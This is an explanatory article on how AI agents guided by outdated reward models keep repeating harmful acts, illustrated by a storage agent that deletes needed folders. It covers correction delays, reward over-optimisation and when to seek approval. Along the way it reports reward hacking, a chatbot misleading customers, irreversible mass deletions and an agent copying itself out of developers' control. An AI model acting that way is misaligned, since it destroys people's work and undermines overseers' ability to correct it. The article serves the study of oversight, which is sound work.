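# Correcting an AI agent after it has acted: outdated reward models and late human objections

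## What the agent, the reward model and the late objection are

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions and carries them out, such as sending an email, running a command or moving a file. Developers often steer an agent with a reward model, a function trained on people's past ratings to predict how people would rate an action or its outcome. Sometimes people object to an action only after the agent has taken it, and the agent can keep repeating the action until someone feeds the objection back into the system. Correcting the agent means getting the objection into whatever part of the system produces the behaviour, which takes time.

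Suppose a company sets an agent to tidy its shared storage. The agent comes to a project folder that nobody has opened in two years, which it can DELETE or KEEP. The reward model scores DELETE at +3 and KEEP at +1, because the people who rated earlier clean-ups liked free space and none of them had lost anything. So the agent deletes the folder. Some days later the owner goes looking for it, and she would rate the deletion −10.

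### The parts

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error using a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off at random, and over many attempts it learns to switch the heater on when the room is cold, because that earns more reward. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network that gives a probability for each available action.

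The thermostat's reward is easy to write down, but nobody has a formula for "a folder worth keeping". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that most real tasks come without a score, and the goal exists only in the user's intentions. The general name for that user is the overseer, the person or people whose approval the agent should earn. The paper considers one agent with one user and deliberately sets aside the question of whose preferences count. On a shared drive, the people who rated the earlier clean-ups are overseers, but so is the folder's owner, who may never have met them.

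An agent that learns by trial and error may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues called it "prohibitively expensive" to have an overseer score all of that directly. Instead, they asked people to compare pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and fitted a neural network, the reward model, to the answers. On Atari video games, a training run lasted 50 million timesteps, while people answered about 5,500 comparisons of 25-step clips. People therefore saw roughly half of one percent of what the agent did, and the reward model scored all of it. Five thousand labels took about five hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Similarly, a storage agent that asked someone about each of a hundred thousand folders would save nobody any time.

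The scores have no natural unit. In the usual method, which Lambert sets out in detail, developers fit them so that the probability of a person preferring option *i* to option *j* is

P(*i* preferred to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the two scores. Only the difference matters; add 100 to both and the prediction stays the same. On this reading, +3 against +1 is a prediction that the overseer would favour deletion about 88 times in 100. Put the owner's −10 in place of the +3 and the figure drops to about one in 60,000. (No human rater is that consistent. Christiano and colleagues built in a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, however far apart the scores are.)

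The reward model in the example is outdated, meaning that nobody has yet trained it on an objection that the overseer has or will have. It may still predict quite well what people say about a deletion on the day it happens.

When people rate an agent can matter a great deal. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot on ratings that simulated customers gave at the end of each conversation. Satisfaction rose during training, while real utility, which depended on the product's price and whether it met the customer's requirement, fell below zero. The chatbot told one customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, when neither did. When the simulated customers gave their ratings after learning how the purchase had turned out, satisfaction and utility rose together. The storage case is only loosely similar, since the chatbot won its early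 ratings by misleading people and the storage agent misleads no one. But in both cases, the early rating comes from someone who hasn't yet seen the result.

A reward model covers only how good an outcome is. The agent's predictions of what will follow an act, including what people will do, make up its world model. For example, the world model would include the prediction that the owner will want the folder in March, while the reward model would rate deleting a folder its owner needs as bad. Either model can be wrong while the other is right.

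### Consulting the reward model, or carrying its scores in the weights

Some agents consult the reward model at the moment of choice. Such an agent is a planner. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, describe the procedure for agents that operate a computer. A language model proposes several candidate acts. A world model simulates each candidate *k* steps ahead, a reward function scores each simulated future, and the agent executes the act whose future scores highest. On the shared drive the candidates are DELETE and KEEP, the scores come back as +3 and +1, and the folder goes. (In R-WoM the scorer is itself a language model that ranks the simulated futures against the task's goal, and nobody fitted it to an overseer's ratings. A reward model trained on human feedback would occupy the same place.)

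Most language-model agents, by contrast, use a reward model only during training, before release. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert notes that the resulting network is often the one users get. The agent doesn't consult the reward model when it acts, but the high score for deleting stale folders has left a tendency to delete them in the network's weights. Such tendencies can also come from sources other than human approval, since current training recipes include tasks whose results a program can check.

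Suppose the company retrains the reward model so that DELETE scores −10. The planner needs no further update. The next time it meets a folder of this kind, it compares −10 with +1 and keeps the folder. Leike and colleagues count it as an advantage of planning agents that they can adapt to a changed reward model without gathering new experience in the environment. The trained policy keeps deleting such folders because its weights haven't changed. Developers need to train it again with the corrected reward model. Until then, an operator who inspects only the reward model will see the right score and miss that the policy still deletes the folders.

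Some systems combine these designs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes reward models that filter out a trained network's poor outputs at run time. Correcting the reward model in such a system changes the filter immediately, but the old policy still generates the candidates. If that policy proposes DELETE every time, the filter has no better candidate to accept.

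An agent can also learn from corrections without any change to its weights. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) left the language model frozen and gave it an external memory. After failing a task, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote itself a short when–then rule for next time. On a benchmark of simulated conversations with bank customers, these corrections raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a commercial language model, from 24.8% to 39.7%, averaged over four attempts at each task. This gain came under favourable conditions, since the corrections were always right, they arrived as soon as the task ended, and the later attempts were at the same tasks. A stored rule also helps only if the agent searches its memory first.

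### From the act to changed behaviour

A late objection is human disapproval that arrives after the agent has carried out the act. Its arrival alone changes nothing in the agent. Several things have to happen first, and for the storage agent they might go like this:

| Day | Stage | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Act | The agent deletes the folder. |
| 5 | Notice | The owner looks for the folder and can't find it. |
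| 6 | Objection | She complains to the storage team. |
| 8 | Label | An engineer connects the complaint to the deletion and records −10 against it. |
| 20 | Retraining | Developers finish training the reward model on the new label and, if the agent runs on a trained policy, the policy as well. |
| 22 | Changed behaviour | The updated agent goes into service and keeps the next such folder. |

The day counts in this example are invented, but the order of events is not. The correction delay is the time from the agent's act until its behaviour reflects the objection, which is 22 days here. A team that measures from the complaint will report 16 days and leave out the six days when nobody knew anything was wrong. Throughout the delay, the agent keeps working and treats every similar folder the same way.

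Real delays range from hours to months. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that deployed agents should never stop learning. Most providers of large language models, they write, release a new model every few months. Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day, has the data for its next update within one and a half to two hours of a deployment. If updates came only every few months, day 22 in the table could easily become day 100.

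Retraining and redeploying within two hours would help the storage agent less than it seems to. Programmers using Cursor Tab accept or reject a suggestion almost immediately, but the owner of a deleted folder takes five days to notice. The faster cycle would cut the delay from 22 days to a little over eight, and only faster noticing, reporting and labelling could shorten it further.

In online training, operators keep updating the reward model with new human feedback while the agent is learning or working. If they freeze the reward model, the agent goes on optimising against it without new feedback. Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when all the comparisons come from the beginning of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played the same volley over and over. Leike and colleagues explain that without further feedback, nobody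 can correct the loopholes the agent finds. The owner can still object after the reward model is frozen, but her objections no longer change it.

Online training also has a limit, according to the same paper. Feedback on an agent's behaviour is "only reactive", because it concerns outcomes that have already occurred. It can prevent the agent from deleting the next folder, but it can't restore the first. An act is irreversible if nobody can undo its harm once the objection arrives, so whether the deletion is irreversible depends on the storage system. The owner who notices on day 5 can recover her folder if the drive keeps deleted folders for thirty days, but not if it purges them every night.

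The planning horizon is how far ahead the agent counts consequences when it chooses. It lies on the same line of days and also starts at the act. In the planner that Mei and colleagues describe, it is the number *k* of simulated steps. If the simulation stops at day 3, it leaves out the owner's search on day 5. A larger *k* doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. Mei and colleagues tested three language models, all since superseded, which picked the true next state of a screen from two candidates 77 to 86% of the time. When the models had to write out a whole procedure, the result matched the reference in only 50 to 65% of cases, or 85 to 95% with relevant tutorials.

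Many agents have no sharp cut-off and use a discount factor instead, a number γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. The agent then maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With one step per day and γ = 0.9, a reward of −10 on day 5 counts for about −5.9 on day 0. Lambert reports that developers who train language models on human feedback usually set γ to 1, which means no discounting. That sounds far-sighted, but the standard set-up treats a whole answer as one act with one score, so there are no later steps to count. (Developers can also model a long exchange as many steps.) A longer horizon in any case helps only if the reward model gives a low score to what the agent then foresees.

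### Objections that never come

Suppose the owner left the company last year, and the folder held the only record of a supplier's promise. The deletion did harm, but nobody will ever find out that the record is missing, so nobody will object. The reward model's score stays at +3. The model is wrong but not outdated, because there will never be an objection that it should be updated to reflect.

Faster retraining does nothing here because nobody can see the harm. Liang and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2024 by Lang and colleagues on a worse version of the problem, in which people who can't fully observe an assistant's acts give feedback that could train it to deceive them. Leike and colleagues mention delayed effects among the reasons people may be unable to judge an outcome unaided, and propose training other agents to help them evaluate it. People would need that help even if there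 were no delay in correcting the agent.

On day 3, the two cases look the same to the agent's operator, because in both a folder is gone and nobody has complained. If the operator records that silence as approval, they add a new label in favour of DELETE two days before the owner looks for the folder.

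## Why the agent acts before it has learned of the objection

The storage agent deletes the folder on day 0 because deletion has the highest score on day 0. An agent that consults its reward model chooses by the rule

aₜ = argmaxₐ r̂(a; θₜ)

Here r̂(a; θₜ) is the reward the model predicts for act *a*, and argmax picks the act with the largest prediction. θₜ is the model's parameters at time *t*, the numbers that training has set so far. A planner applies the same rule to the discounted sum of predicted rewards over a simulated future.

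An objection can change the choice only through θₜ, and θₜ changes only after someone has labelled the objection and retrained the model. On day 0 the agent compares +3 with +1. The owner's −10 is in neither number, so it makes no difference how strongly she would object. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) describes a similar rule for agents that learn while they work, in which the agent picks the act with the highest estimate and each estimate uses only the rewards that have arrived so far.

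The plain rule also doesn't account for how much evidence supports a score. A +3 based on a thousand ratings counts the same as a +3 based on none. To change this, developers have to add a penalty for thin evidence or make the agent ask before it acts.

A trained policy can lag further behind, since its weights reflect the reward model of the last training run.

### Where the objection drops out

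Suppose the planner's world model predicts that the folder disappears, free space grows and nothing else happens. The reward model might give −10 to "an owner has lost work she needed", but that event never occurs in the simulation, so the −10 is never counted. Retraining the reward model won't help if the engineer assigns the −10 to the loss rather than to the deletion. The planner will delete the next folder too, because it still won't predict a loss. The world model has to learn that owners come back for old folders, for instance from records of which ones people later searched for.

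Suppose the world model does predict that someone will complain about the missing project folder, as a language model trained on a lot of office email could. The simulated future then includes an angry message on day 6. But the raters judged earlier clean-ups on the day they happened, and none of those clean-ups came with a complaint, so the reward model has learned nothing about complaints. It scores the future +3 with or without the message, and the agent still deletes the folder.

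A prediction affects the agent's choice only if the reward model gives it some weight, whereas a person who expects a complaint usually treats it as a reason to stop. The agent could correctly predict that developers will retrain the reward model on day 20 and that the new version will score the deletion at −10. It would still delete, because it scores the future with θ₀, not θ₂₀.

The objection can also fall beyond the planning horizon, even if the world model predicts it and the reward model gives it the proper weight.

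If a planner keeps its simulated futures, its operator can often tell what went wrong by reading them. If a future contains no complaint, that suggests the world model is at fault. If it contains a complaint but removing it leaves the score unchanged, the reward model is at fault. A trained policy leaves no such record, so its operator has to infer the cause from its behaviour.

### Why acts that nobody has rated score too high

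Raters see a small fraction of what an agent could do, and the reward model extrapolates to the rest. If the rated clean-ups all involved temporary files and old installers, the model may have learned little more than to give higher scores for freeing more space. It would then apply that rule to a project folder, which is unlike anything in its data.

When the model extrapolates, it can underrate some acts and overrate others. The agent does the acts that the model overrates and skips the ones it underrates, so nobody discovers the underrating. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives a small example with three options that are all worth zero. Each option's value is estimated with an error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. That average rises to about 1.5 with ten options and about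 2.5 with a hundred. An agent that considers more acts therefore expects more from the one it picks, even when every act is worthless.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) puts the effect into a formula for choosing the best-measured of several candidates. Leaving out any error that all the candidates share, the winner's score is too high on average by

(1 − h²) · σ · κ

where σ is the spread of the measured scores, κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws (the 0.85 above), and h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the candidates. If the scores are all signal, h² is 1 and the winner is as good as it looks. For acts that nobody has rated, the scores are mostly guesswork, so h² is close to 0 and nearly all of the winner's apparent lead is error.

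The same source considers the case of a single harmful candidate, which fits the storage agent well. Suppose that deleting some kind of folder is truly 4 points worse than keeping it, and that the model's error has a standard deviation of 4 points. The agent deletes the folder only when the error is large enough to make deletion score higher than keeping, which happens for about 16% of such kinds of folder. In those cases, the score for deletion is too high by about 6 points on average. The reward model will therefore look much less accurate to an operator who checks only the deletions than to one who checks a random sample of folders.

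More ratings shrink random error, but they don't remove the whole problem. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the placement of refugees in cities and built the simulation so that no placement rule could beat random assignment. A published method, which uses a fitted model to pick the placements and to predict their benefit, reported employment gains of around 60%. Published studies of the real problem report gains of 22 to 75%. (One of the teams behind those studies has since developed estimates that don't depend on a fitted model, in order to establish the gains properly.)

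One cause is regularisation, a penalty that developers add in training so that a model doesn't fit noise. It pushes estimates towards zero where data are scarce. Bastani and colleagues show that the resulting bias can be small and stable on cases like the training data but large on the cases that an optimised rule prefers. So a reward model can pass every test on held-out ratings and still be badly wrong about the act the agent ranks highest.

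Some invented numbers show how this works on the shared drive. Let the reward model start from +3 for any deletion and learn a correction for each kind of folder. The right correction for project folders is −13, which would bring the score down to −10. Under a common form of regularisation called ridge regression, the correction after *n* ratings of −10 is

−13 · n / (n + λ)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With no ratings the correction is 0 and the score stays at +3. If λ is 9, one objection lowers the score only to +1.7, which still beats KEEP at +1, and the agent goes on deleting. A second objection lowers it to about +0.6, and the agent stops.

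Researchers who train language models have run into the same problem. In over-optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality doesn't. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) names extrapolation to answers unlike the reward model's training data as a primary cause. Such answers also tend to become more frequent as training goes on. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies. The language model learned to keep apologising, and the training run collapsed.

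*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked a proxy score and a "gold" score, which stood for true quality, step by step in a medical task. Both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy kept climbing to 72%. In a science task, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

### Acts that the agent has never tried

An agent that learns by trial and error has to stumble on an overrated act before it can exploit it, which gives people some chance to see and rate the early instances. A planning agent can skip that stage because its world model predicts the results of action sequences it has never carried out. People may therefore first see the act when the agent carries it out at full scale, which is too late for online training to prevent it.

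Suppose the storage agent has only ever deleted single folders. While planning, it simulates merging every department's drive into one, keeping the newest file under each name and deleting the rest. This would free forty times as much space as any clean-up that people have rated. A reward model that has learned to give higher scores for freeing more space might give the merge +60. The merge runs overnight. Two departments each had a file called "budget", and the older one is deleted.

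The argument holds even if people's judgement is perfect and the agent's only goal is to maximise the reward model's score. It is impractical to consult people about every act, so the agent relies on the model, which only has to be wrong about some unfamiliar situations. These vastly outnumber familiar ones, and a function fitted to a narrow sample will quite likely score some of them above anything in the sample. Similarly, when researchers search for the input that an image classifier rates as most dog-like, the result is not a picture of a dog.

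How much this matters depends on how widely the agent searches. A planner that ranks a handful of candidates proposed by a language model will mostly choose between ordinary acts, and may never consider the merged drive. A more capable planner considers more possibilities, including stranger ones. Better reward models may generalise well enough for their top-scoring plans to be acceptable, if not ideal. Whether they will is still an open question, and the standard is demanding because the model has to be roughly right about every plan the search can reach.

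### Counting the acts inside the delay

Once the agent has settled on a bad act, the damage is the rate at which it repeats the act multiplied by the correction delay. The delay was 22 days in the previous section's timeline. A faster company might have a delay of 5 days: 3 for owners to notice, 1 for an engineer to label the complaint and 1 for retraining. If the agent makes two deletions a day that owners will reject, it makes 2 × 5 = 10 of them before its behaviour changes.

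| Change to the process | Delay in days | Rejected deletions, one kind of folder | Four kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| Retraining takes an hour | about 4 | about 8 | about 32 |
| Owners notice at once | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Both | about 1 | about 2 | about 8 |

Engineers can cut retraining time from a day to an hour on their own, which saves about two folders, but getting owners to notice deletions immediately would save six. Sending the owner a message at the moment of deletion might be enough, provided she reads it.

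The last column assumes four unrelated kinds of folder, such as project files, legal records, design drafts and test data, each of which comes up twice a day. A complaint about a legal record doesn't change how the reward model scores the deletion of design drafts, so the agent deletes ten folders of each kind before it is corrected. If the kinds were related, a single correction could cover all four, but this would save folders only if the kinds came up one after another. When all four come up in the same week, the agent deletes 40 folders either way, because the correction doesn't arrive until day 5.

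The count also depends on the first day's two objections being enough to change the agent's choice, as they were in the regularisation example. Complaints will keep arriving even after the correction has worked. If the agent deleted a folder between day 2 and day 5, its owner notices between day 5 and day 8, so six of the ten complaints arrive after the agent has stopped. An operator who doesn't check the deletion dates could easily conclude that the retraining failed.

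### When delay adds to the loss and when it multiplies it

Researchers in online learning, the study of agents that learn from feedback while they act, have worked out how this loss grows over time. They measure it as regret, which is how much less reward an agent earns than if it had always taken the single best action. Joulani and colleagues found that delay adds to regret in some problems and multiplies it in others.

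Delay adds when the rewards are stochastic, meaning that each act's rewards come from a fixed distribution that doesn't change over time. Joulani and colleagues also assume that the length of a delay has nothing to do with whether the outcome was good or bad. Under those conditions the extra regret is at most

Σᵢ Δᵢ · E[Gᵢ]

where Δᵢ is the gap between act *i* and the best act, and Gᵢ is the largest number of times that the agent has taken act *i* and is still waiting to hear about it. On the shared drive, the gap between keeping the folder (+1) and deleting it (truly −10) is 11 points, and ten deletions are outstanding. The delay therefore costs at most about 110 points. For problems with several kinds of situation, Joulani and colleagues suggest running the procedure separately for each, which gives 440 points for four kinds of folder.

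In the proof, the agent keeps a queue of reports for each kind of act. When its learning algorithm needs the result of a deletion, it takes the next report in the queue, whichever deletion that report came from. If the queue is empty, the agent goes on deleting until a report arrives. Because all the reports come from the same distribution, an old one is as useful as a new one. The delay therefore causes a one-time loss, which grows little or not at all if the agent runs for ten years instead of one.

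Always taking the best-looking act works badly when reports are delayed, though. In *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021) studied a standard algorithm that picks the act with the highest optimistic estimate. With *K* acts and a fixed delay of *d* rounds, its extra regret can reach the order of K · d, because the agent repeats the top-ranked act until bad reports arrive, then switches to the next and waits again. An algorithm that spreads its choices evenly over all the acts still in contention waits for all the reports at the same time, so its extra regret is only about *d*. Lancewicki and colleagues estimate that it needs roughly Km + d rounds to collect *m* reports on every act, while the other algorithm may need K(m + d). With five acts, ten reports each and a delay of 100 rounds, that is 150 rounds against 550.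 However, spreading choices evenly means deliberately trying bad acts, which is acceptable for web advertisements but unwise when the acts affect folders without a backup.

Delay multiplies regret when the rewards are adversarial, meaning that they can change in any way from one round to the next, as if an opponent had chosen them. A report on last week's deletion may then be no guide to this week's. The method of Joulani and colleagues runs several copies of a learning algorithm. Each copy makes one choice, then waits for the report on it before making another. With ten reports outstanding, the method needs eleven copies, and each learns from an eleventh of the experience. If regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as it usually does, the eleven copies together have a regret bound √11, or about 3.3, times as large.

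Joulani and colleagues' proof that this multiplication is unavoidable covers only agents that also learn what the acts they didn't take would have earned. An agent that learns only what its own acts earned can do somewhat better. According to *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (2016), its best achievable regret over *T* rounds is of the order of √((K + d)T), ignoring logarithmic factors. With two acts and a delay of ten rounds, that is about 2.4 times the regret without delay.

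"Adds" and "multiplies" are therefore rough labels. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) distinguishes the two cases more usefully, by whether the extra regret from delay keeps growing as the agent runs. It doesn't when rewards are stochastic, but when they are adversarial it grows with √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. If every report is ten rounds late, √D is 100 after 1,000 rounds and 1,000 after 100,000 rounds.

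A real shared drive is somewhere in between. The stochastic result is a fair guide as long as folder owners' preferences about old projects change little from month to month. But if a reorganisation revives half the old projects, the reports in the queue describe preferences people no longer have.

All of these results treat each choice as separate. In reinforcement learning an act also changes what the agent faces next, and the learner typically receives its feedback on a whole episode, a sequence of H steps. Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2021), in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, found that delay still only adds to regret when the environment is stochastic. Their extra term grows in proportion to

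H · S · A · E[τ]

where S is the number of situations, A the number of acts and E[τ] the expected delay, with a further factor that depends on the algorithm. As on the shared drive, a delay costs more when the agent has more kinds of situation to learn about. Missing feedback can leave the policy unchanged for many episodes, and the agent repeats its poor choices throughout. Howson and colleagues assume that the agent already knows the reward function and has to learn how the environment responds, which is the reverse of the storage agent's problem, but they expect the extension to unknown rewards to be fairly straightforward. They also compared updating the policy as soon as any feedback arrives with waiting until a batch has built up, and the two came out with similar guarantees.

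Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour proved the first regret bounds for reinforcement learning with adversarial costs and delayed feedback in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (2020). Over *K* episodes, regret was of the order of √(K + D) for an agent that learns the costs of all actions and (K + D)^(2/3) for one that learns only the costs of its own. *Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback* (2022) improved the bound for the second agent to √(K + D). The latest result, in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* by Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), has a delay term of H³√D, where H is the length of an episode. The proven minimum is H√D, so better algorithms could reduce the dependence on H but won't stop regret from growing with √D.

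The assumption that good and bad feedback arrive equally fast fits the storage agent worst. Free space shows up at once, while the owner of a deleted folder takes days to notice. For the first few days nearly all the feedback is favourable, so an average of the reports received so far makes deletion look better than it is. Lancewicki and Segal's team gives the example of clinical trials, where some side effects take longer than others to surface. When delay is unrelated to the outcome, the extra regret in their bound depends on the median delay, because the first half of the reports to arrive is representative of the rest. When the two are related, the learner has to wait for nearly all the reports. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a gap of 0.2 between the best act and the next best, the bound depends on how long it takes for 95% of the reports to arrive.

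Some reports never arrive. In *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, Han (2026) constructs situations that differ only in outcomes that are never reported. An agent sees the same evidence in all of them, so it can't tell which act is better, and no algorithm can keep its loss from growing in proportion to running time. In a related example, the report on the worse act arrives immediately more than seven times in eight, yet every learner still loses at least T/32 over *T* rounds in one of two possible situations.

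Han's own algorithm fills in each missing report with the highest possible reward, and so treats silence as approval. When outcomes are either successes or failures, this works if someone reports every failure of an inferior act within some fixed time, even if nobody ever reports a success. That condition fails for the owner who left the company last year, who will never report a failure.

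## Deciding which acts can be corrected afterwards and which need approval first

An agent is of little use if it asks for approval before deleting each folder, but if it never asks and relies on people to object afterwards, it will sometimes destroy work that nobody can replace. How much an operator can safely leave to later correction depends partly on how well agents learn from acts that go wrong, and researchers disagree about that.

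### Whether a bad act corrects itself

*"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) considers agents that never stop learning. Such agents might suffer from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behaviour in new situations. In the discussion below the post, Byrnes argues that this usually corrects itself. When the agent tries an unfamiliar act that it has overrated, it gets bad feedback, lowers its estimate, and doesn't make that particular mistake again.

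Byrnes makes two exceptions. One is irreversible acts, such as an agent copying itself to a server outside its developers' control. The other is an agent that avoids the situations that would teach it better, much as people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to get hooked. He also argues that nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would make a very capable agent safe.

The opposing argument relies on planning agents that cause a disaster in their first real trial, such as the storage agent that merges every department's drive overnight. Both sides accept that an update after an irreversible act comes too late, so they mainly disagree about how much this exception should matter. Most of a storage agent's mistakes will be minor, but one merged drive can do more harm than all the minor mistakes combined.

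Irreversible harm may not be rare, at least for files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing people's file systems. Among the harmful cases with a known outcome, 40% involved data that nobody could fully recover, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. People seldom publicly report files they recovered quickly, so the true shares are probably lower. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but about one in ten noticed only later.

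Whether an agent's act can be corrected afterwards or needs approval first can depend on the agent's environment. *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?* discusses a simulated agent that learns continually and chops down trees as fast as it can until none are left. The trees eventually grow back and the agent recovers. If the simulation were changed slightly so that extinct trees never returned, the agent couldn't recover. One commenter counted the original run as a success, since the agent needed only one bad experience to learn. That's fair, but the agent could use what it learned only because the trees grew back.

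One reader of Byrnes's post objected that he was considering only slightly new situations. The reader argued that several goals can fit all the feedback an agent has received, and that their differences may not show until the agent is far outside its experience. Byrnes answered that an agent that keeps learning keeps getting feedback, which leaves his two exceptions. The reader also argued that a coherent enough agent will stop people from changing its values, and that people won't be able to judge its work on very hard problems. Byrnes largely agreed. He counts an agent's changes to itself as irreversible acts, and he doesn't expect any reward function for judging behaviour to stay reliable all the way to superintelligence. Another reader asked what would happen if circumstances changed faster than people could edit the reward function. Byrnes replied that he was proposing a research direction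 and didn't have a plan.

His claim looks reasonable for acts that people can reverse and whose results they can judge. But even then, an agent may not retain what a correction teaches it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and defined one outcome in each game as a catastrophe. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. Some agents received an immediate penalty for each catastrophe, larger than anything they could win in a whole game of Pong, yet they never stopped causing catastrophes.

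The researchers traced this to forgetting. An agent that stays out of the forbidden zone no longer encounters the penalty, and further training gradually overwrites what it learned. Even after one agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a forbidden move kept swinging between about one in a billion and 0.3. The algorithms are old, but the result is a good reason to keep testing a corrected agent on its old mistakes. Further learning could also change an agent's goals. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes how, after release, goals could spread between copies of an agent through a shared memory.

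### When asking is worth the wait

Let *p* be the chance that the overseer will reject an act, and *L* the loss if she does. The loss includes the cost of repairing what people can repair and the harm that they can't. Waiting for an answer costs *c*, and an act that nobody rejects brings a benefit *b*. If the agent acts at once, it can expect

(1 − p) · b − p · L

If it asks first, and drops the act when the answer is no, it can expect

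(1 − p) · b − c

The benefit is the same either way, so it cancels out, and the agent should ask when

p · L > c

A very useful clean-up is therefore no reason to skip the question. (If waiting makes the clean-up less useful, that loss belongs in *c*.)

Suppose owners reject 2% of deletions and waiting for an answer costs 1 point.

| Act | Loss if rejected | Expected loss | Cost of asking | Cheaper choice |
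| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move a folder to a recoverable bin | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | Act |
| Delete a folder permanently | 500 | 10 | 1 | Ask |
| Move ten similar folders to the bin before any correction takes hold | 50 | 1 | 1, for a single question | Equal |

The last row repeats the low-stakes act ten times during a five-day correction delay, and acting first is now no better than asking first. This tie holds only if one answer settles all ten cases, for example because all the owners agree on whether to keep old project folders. If each owner has her own view, the agent has to ask ten times, for a total loss of 10, and acting first is still much better.

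Delay can also turn a cheap act into an expensive one. Suppose the bin keeps folders for thirty days and then purges them. An owner who complains in time costs 5 points, and one who complains too late costs 500. If a share *u* of the complaints come too late, the expected loss is

0.02 × (5 + 495u)

This exceeds 1 when *u* is above about 9%. So the agent should ask first if more than one complaint in eleven comes after the purge, even though anyone could restore the folder on the day it goes into the bin. Keeping folders for ninety days may well be less of a burden than asking.

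The rule also assumes that the person who answers will spot a bad act. If she catches only a share *q* of the acts that owners would later reject, the left side becomes q · p · L. For a permanent deletion that is 10q, so asking is worthwhile only if she catches more than one bad deletion in ten. A storage engineer who has never opened the folder might not catch that many, so the agent would do better to ask the owner.

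### Where the estimate can come from

The outdated reward model is a poor source for *p*. None of the clean-ups in its training data drew a complaint, so any estimate based on it will put the chance of an objection near zero. If that estimate is 0.1%, the expected loss from a permanent deletion is only 0.5 and the agent goes ahead. With the true figure of 2%, it is 10. (The scores of +3 and +1 do imply a 12% chance that the overseer would prefer KEEP. But that describes a mild preference among raters who had lost nothing, and says little about how often an owner will turn up angry.)

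Records of past deletions give a better estimate of *p*, as long as the operator counts only those old enough for the owner to have noticed. If none of *n* such deletions drew an objection, a standard rule of thumb puts the true objection rate below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Permanent deletion without asking makes sense only if *p* is below 0.2%, so the operator would need about 1,500 permanent deletions without an objection. For moving files to the recoverable bin, *p* only has to be below 20%, so fifteen such deletions are enough. This method doesn't account for owners who never find out what they lost, and it can't be used for an act the agent has never taken.

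One way for operators to spot new acts that a reward model may score unreliably is to compare the scores of several reward models, which developers train on the same ratings from different random starts. Suppose five models all score the deletion of temporary files at about +3, but score the deletion of a project folder at +4, +3, +1, −2 and −6. The ratings evidently don't settle whether the agent should delete the folder, so it should ask first. This check can miss errors when the ratings are all misleading in the same way. For example, if all five models have learned to reward free space, they will all score the deletion of the project folder at +3.

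Novelty is another sign that an act may need approval first. Detecting that an act looks unlike the rated ones is easier than scoring it, because detection doesn't require judging whether the act is good. A detector would probably flag the merged drive, but it might miss the project folder, which could look much like a folder of old installers. It would also flag many harmless new acts. Having the agent ask about flagged acts is safer than building a permanent novelty penalty into the reward, which would teach the agent to avoid change even where people would welcome it.

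An agent can also compare the acts it rates highest with the acts that people praised. If a simple classifier can easily tell the two groups apart, the agent has either found a better way to do its job or found an error in its reward model. It can't tell which, so it should suspect the reward model and ask. In one toy video game, the player rescues small figures, and a yellow bar grows with each rescue. The reward model learned to reward the yellow bar, but it gave even higher scores to a big yellow frowning face that appeared whenever the player blew up a figure, so the agent learned to blow them up. A classifier immediately separated the frowning faces from the rescues.

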